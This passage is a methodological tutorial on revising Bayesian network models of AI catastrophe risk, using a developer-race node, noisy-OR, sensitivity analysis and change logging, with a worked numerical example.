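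The forecaster thinks R is equally likely with or without A, so the two nodes need no arrow between them. This is a simplification, since a race might bring transformative AI sooner. If A had a probability of 70% with a race and 50% without one, R's probability given A would be 58%, and the averages below would have to weight the race case at 58% instead of 50%.

Next, the forecaster checks whether the model already contains the race under another name. *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, a textbook chapter, warns that beginners often create separate nodes for what should be different values of one node. In its example, a couple find their second car missing, either because a thief has stolen it or because their daughter has borrowed it. With a node for each explanation, the table for "car missing" needs a probability for the impossible case where the car is both stolen and borrowed.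 The chapter's solution is one node with three values: at home, borrowed or stolen. If the AI model already had a node for "developers keep their testing promises", the forecaster should likewise merge it with R.

An existing estimate can also overlap with the new node by already assuming a race. If the forecaster's notes justify the 30% with "developers are racing and will cut corners", then 30% is the probability of M given a race, and it belongs in the new table's line for a race. If the notes contain no such assumption, the 30% is an average over worlds with and without a race. The rest of this example treats it as an average.

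### Two answers to the same question

The forecaster now estimates M separately for each case and writes 0.5 with a race and 0.2 without one. These imply:

P(M given A) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

The recorded value is 0.30. The same conflict arose in Pilditch's toy example, where adding a parent changed his 24% to about 17%. The linear programme from the section on language models can detect such conflicts, but choosing which number to change takes judgement. These are four ways to resolve this conflict, with C's table still unchanged.

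| Response | R | M with a race | M without | M given A | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the old number | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 4.59% |
| Lower one new number | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 4.02% |
| Adjust both new numbers | 50% | 43.7% | 16.3% | 30% | 4.02% |
| Make a race less likely | 33.3% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 4.02% |

The third response keeps the forecaster's view of how much a race matters, since the odds of M remain four times as high with a race as without one. It follows a method from *Modifying Bayesian Networks by Probability Constraints* (Peng and Ding, 2012). Their software multiplies each entry in a table by the required overall probability divided by the current one, rescales each line so that it adds up to 1, and repeats until the overall probability matches the required one. Peng and Ding tested whether the calculation works, not whether keeping the old ratio gives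 better forecasts.

### Whether to preserve the old number

Some economists and philosophers have argued for "reverse Bayesianism", the general rule that a person who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. The rule is easiest to apply when a node gains a new possible value. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the leading developer will be American and a 40% chance that it will be Chinese, then realises that it could be an international project and gives that 10%. Keeping the ratio at 3 to 2 lowers the other two probabilities to 54% and 36%.

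Adding R is a different kind of change because it splits each old possibility in two. The rule would keep M at 30%, but Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample for this kind of change too in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Someone wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the difficulty of its language matters as well. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably chose a film with easy language. They associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. This change is reasonable even though they have seen no new evidence about the film.

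A defender of the rule could say that this person is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the person couldn't have drawn the conclusion without thinking of language difficulty. For a risk model, it matters little which description is right, because in either case the forecaster has noticed something relevant that the old number left out. Schipper (2025) similarly shows that someone slightly unsure of their old probabilities may drop them when they become aware of a new event. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* concludes that the standard arguments constrain such changes much less than they constrain responses to evidence.

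Some evidence suggests that people change old estimates too readily. *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology* (Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn, 2024) starts from a case in which rain has a probability of 15%, and the lawn is wet 99% of the time after rain and 5% of the time otherwise. Seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 78%. The owner then learns that the neighbour has a sprinkler, which rarely comes on by accident. Under the paper's approach, the probability of rain stays at 78%, because the 5% already covers other causes of a wet lawn. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the probability of rain to 19%.

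In two experiments, with 237 and 288 people, Fuchs and colleagues gave participants verbal versions of this story and three similar ones. Some participants estimated the probability of the first cause again after learning only that a second cause was possible. Their estimates fell in both experiments, but the fall was statistically significant only in the second. A slight fall could be justified, because nobody had told participants how often the effect happens without the first cause. Still, a forecaster who adds a node should check that its mere presence hasn't shifted the older estimates.

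The choice between 30% and 35% therefore depends on the reasons for each. If the 30% came from a week of reading and the new table from five minutes' thought, the forecaster should fit the table to the 30%. If the forecaster had never considered competition before, 35% may be the better estimate, and the forecaster should record in the log that the rise came from a change of structure. The rest of this example keeps the 30%, using 0.4 and 0.2.

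### Carrying the race through to catastrophe

The forecaster also expects a race to make a misaligned system more dangerous, because competitors would be slower to shut it down. The old probability of C given M was 0.2, and the two new values have to average to that. The weights for this average are the probabilities of R among worlds where the system is misaligned. A race makes misalignment likelier, so those worlds contain more races than average:

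P(R given M) = 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 2/3

Values of 0.24 with a race and 0.12 without one fit:

2/3 × 0.24 + 1/3 × 0.12 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20

If the system isn't misaligned, C stays at 0.01 either way. This table gives all the routes to catastrophe, given A.

| Race | Misaligned | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 24% | 4.8% |
| yes | no | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
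| no | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| no | no | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| | | | **Total** | **6.7%** |

Multiplying 6.7% by 0.6 gives 4.02%, as before. The forecaster has learned nothing about the world, so the headline probability shouldn't move.

It is easy to weight R at 0.5 here by mistake. The average of 0.24 and 0.12 is then 0.18, and the headline appears to be 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 3.66%. A forecaster who trusted that figure might raise 0.24 to 0.28 to bring the average back to 0.20, which would raise the true headline to 4.5%. The order of work also matters, because the correct weight of 2/3 comes from M's table. If the forecaster later changes that table to 43.7% and 16.3%, the weight becomes 73% and the values for C need fitting again.

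The textbook chapter recommends borrowing regression testing from software engineering, which means checking that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. Here the forecaster can rerun the old calculations on the new model. The overall probability of misalignment is still 18%. If a catastrophe happens, the probability that the system was misaligned is still (4.8 + 1.2) / 6.7, or 90%. The laboratory test that doubles the odds of misalignment still raises the headline figure to 5.86%.

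### Observing the race once

Now suppose that in 2028 a second developer breaks its testing promise, so R is true. The forecaster sets R to "yes" and keeps only the two lines of the table that include a race:

P(C given A and R) = (4.8% + 0.3%) / 0.5 = 10.2%

The probability of catastrophe given A has risen from 6.7% to 10.2%, and the headline probability from 4.02% to 6.12%. If 2028 had ended without a race, these probabilities would have fallen to 3.2% and 1.92%. The average of 6.12% and 1.92% is the original headline probability of 4.02%, as it should be for a forecaster who gave the race a 50% chance.

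A Bayes factor gives the same update. Given A, a race is present in 76.1% of the worlds with a catastrophe (5.1 out of 6.7) and 48.1% of those without one (44.9 out of 93.3), so the Bayes factor is 1.58. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.0718 by 1.58 gives odds of 0.1136, which is again a probability of 10.2%.

Setting the node and multiplying by the factor are two ways of making the same update. A forecaster who does both gets 15.2%. Few people would do both within an hour, but it can easily happen over a few months. For example, a forecaster might set R to "yes" in June, then raise C in September after reading an essay arguing that broken testing promises make catastrophe more likely. The second update is justified only for what the essay adds beyond the broken promises themselves.

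### Tables that double, and noisy-OR

Now that M and C depend on A, the table for M has two lines and the table for C has four. Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles a node's table, so a node with ten parents needs 1,024 probabilities. Real networks get large this way. *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables (2013)* reports that HEPAR, a network for diagnosing liver disease, needed more than 3,700 numbers.

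Noisy-OR is a formula that fills in a whole table from one number per parent and a base rate. It rests on two assumptions: each cause can produce the effect alone, and whether it does so is independent of the other causes. If p₀ is the probability of the effect with none of the listed causes, and pᵢ is its probability with only cause i, then:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₀) over the causes present

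Suppose the forecaster adds a second cause of misalignment, T, meaning that no developer has a reliable test for deception. With neither cause, M has a probability of 20%. With only a race it is 40%, and with only T it is 36%. With both causes:

1 − 0.8 × (0.6 / 0.8) × (0.64 / 0.8) = 1 − 0.48 = 52%

The divisions by 0.8 avoid counting the base rate more than once. The 40% and the 36% both include it, so multiplying 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.64 would count it three times and give 69%.

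Adding T also brings back the earlier conflict. If T has a probability of 50% and is independent of R, the four values of 20%, 40%, 36% and 52% average 37%, not 30%. The old 20% and 40% already covered worlds with and without a reliable test, so the base rate included part of T's effect, which the forecaster has to remove. T alone produces misalignment 20% of the time (1 − 0.64 / 0.8), so the new base rate p₀ must satisfy (1 − p₀) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, which gives 11.1%. Recalculating the other three values from this base rate brings the average back to 30%.

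| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable test | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| No reliable test | 28.9% | 46.7% |
| **Average** | **20%** | **40%** |

In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013), Pradhan, Provan and colleagues used the reverse of this calculation on a 448-node medical network. When a user displayed only part of the network, the software raised the base rates, which they call leak probabilities, to account for the causes left out. They proved that this preserves the remaining probabilities as long as no arrows join nodes at the same level.

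Noisy-OR has had more testing than the other methods here. Henrion compared it with an expert's full tables. For one symptom of root disease, the formula needed five numbers instead of 18, and its results differed from the expert's direct answers by at most 15 percentage points. For another symptom, it needed 10 numbers instead of 54. This shows that the formula can reproduce one expert's judgments, but not that either version diagnoses trees correctly. *A Score-and-Search Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Noisy-OR Relations (2020)* found the noisy-OR pattern in a significant share of the relations in standard benchmark networks. Experiments also suggest that people estimate the formula's few numbers more accurately than a full table when the causes act independently.

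Parents often don't act independently. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, which grew out of defence work, says they seldom do in the networks its method is meant for. The textbook chapter gives the extreme example that swallowing either acid or alkali may kill someone, but swallowing both may not. Careless use of noisy-OR can leave a network poorly calibrated. The chapter suggests asking whether one cause changes the way another works. In this model it may, because a race could tempt developers to ignore a test even if they had one. If so, the forecaster should estimate all four lines directly.

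### Intermediate nodes and reusable fragments

When many parents influence a node in only a few ways, an intermediate node can summarise each group. Six yes-or-no causes of misalignment would need a table of 64 lines. If three of them matter because they rush the safety work and three because they make the system harder to understand, the forecaster can add a node for each group. The two new nodes then need eight lines each and the misalignment node needs four, which makes 20.

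Henrion's network combines waterlogging and cold stress in one node, because the pathologist judged that they harm a tree's roots in the same way. This cut four other tables to a third of their previous size. The textbook chapter describes a network that predicts the health of a missing person when rescuers find them. Its designers grouped temperature and weather under a node for wind chill, and the person's physical and mental health under a node for their condition when lost.

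Adding an intermediate node can also reveal a missing cause. Henrion's expert first drew arrows from the weather records to two nodes, one for cold stress in the orchard and one for regional reports of cold stress. He later realised that these two would be related even if the weather records were known. The missing node was actual cold stress in the region, a shared cause of both. The example at the start of this report, with two reports of one laboratory test, needed the same repair.

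The saving comes from leaving out arrows, which would be a mistake if, for example, a race also affected M in ways the intermediate node didn't cover. These examples show that experienced modellers find the technique useful, but a comparison of forecasts made with and without it would be stronger evidence.

A forecaster can also reuse groups of nodes. *Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 2013) proposes storing knowledge as fragments, which are small sets of related nodes with their arrows and probabilities. A fragment contains the tables for its "resident" nodes, while the probabilities of its "input" nodes come from elsewhere. The paper's examples concern military intelligence, where an analyst doesn't know in advance how many missile batteries there are. The analyst can add a copy of a fragment for each suspected battery, and any correction to the original carries over to every copy.

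A risk model could use a fragment for each of three leading developers, with R as an input and the misalignment of that developer's system as a resident node. All three copies must share one R. Suppose each system is misaligned with probability 40% in a race and 20% otherwise, independently once R is known. The probability that all three are misaligned is then:

0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 3.6%

If each copy has its own R, the result is 0.3³ = 2.7%, because the model has lost the shared cause. *SPOOK (2013)*, which presents a rival system, compares fragments to programming macros, which a computer pastes into a program before running it. Fragments are flexible, but the finished network doesn't keep the structure used to build it. They are a design proposal illustrated with examples, and a forecaster with only one developer to model gains little from them.

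### Finding the numbers that matter

The four-node model has seven numbers that aren't fixed at zero, and they don't all deserve equal care. Sensitivity analysis changes one number at a time and records the effect on the result. Henrion gives a simple formula for the effect of a cause:

sensitivity of C to R = P(C given R) − P(C given no R)

Given A, the sensitivity is 10.2% − 3.2%, or 7 percentage points. If R's true probability is 60% instead of 50%, the probability of catastrophe given A is 0.7 points too low, and the headline probability is 0.42 points too low. The sensitivity along a chain of causes is the product of the sensitivities of its links. Each of these sensitivities is at most 1, so an error in an early cause tends to shrink down the chain.

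The ranking depends on what counts as an equal error. The table shows how many percentage points the headline probability rises after two kinds of change.

| Number | Value | Adding one point | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, misaligned system in a race | 24% | 0.12 | 1.77 |
| M, with a race | 40% | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| A | 60% | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| R | 50% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| C, misaligned system without a race | 12% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
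| M, without a race | 20% | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| C, no misaligned system | 1% | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The 1% ranks first in one column and last in the other. Henrion thinks equal errors in log-odds are more realistic, because few people who write 1% could as easily have meant 11%. That favours the last column, so the forecaster should work on the 24% next.

Reasoning backwards from evidence can magnify errors in the inputs. In Henrion's orchard example, weather records make cold stress in the region 95% likely, but nobody has reported any. If the chance that nobody would report existing cold stress is 2.5%, the probability of cold stress falls to 33%. If that chance is 10%, the probability falls only to 67%. A 7.5-point change in one input changes the result by over 30 points because the two pieces of evidence conflict.

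Researchers have tested how much such errors matter, with mixed results. Drużdżel's teaching slides, *Building Bayesian Networks* (2024), tell students not to worry too much about precise probabilities, and *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) cites experiments that seem to support this advice. But *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) reports considerable sensitivity in a real cancer network with about 1,000 numbers. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011), Chan and Darwiche prove limits on how far changing one number can move a result, and note that small changes matter a great deal in some realistic cases. Running a sensitivity analysis on one's own model is safer than relying on a general rule.

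### Logging the change

The textbook chapter says the most important part of a modeller's records is the history of important design decisions, and it recommends archiving every version of a model. Pradhan and colleagues built version control into their software, which stored added and deleted nodes and arrows as well as changes to tables. Both are practitioners' advice. The chapter acknowledges that nobody has fully tested its overall method, and neither work measures whether keeping a log improves forecasts. The reason to keep a log is that some questions can't be answered later without one.

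A log for this example needs only a few lines.

| Date | Change | Source | Reason | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | Added R at 50%, with its definition | Own judgement | Competition affects both M and C | 4.02%, unchanged |
| 10 January 2027 | Split M into 40% and 20% | Own judgement, fitted to the old 30% | First guess of 50% and 20% implied 35%; the 30% had better support | 4.02%, unchanged |
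| 10 January 2027 | Split C given M into 24% and 12% | Own judgement, fitted to the old 20% | A race would delay a shutdown | 4.02%, unchanged |
| 4 June 2028 | Set R to "yes" | Second developer's release notes | Definition met | 4.02% to 6.12% |

The rejected 50% belongs in the log because it records a doubt. If evidence later suggests that competition matters more than the forecaster assumed, they can check the entry to see that the first guess was higher and why they rejected it. The June entry also helps the forecaster avoid double-counting evidence from the September essay. Before raising C, they can look up "broken testing promises" and find that the model already includes them.
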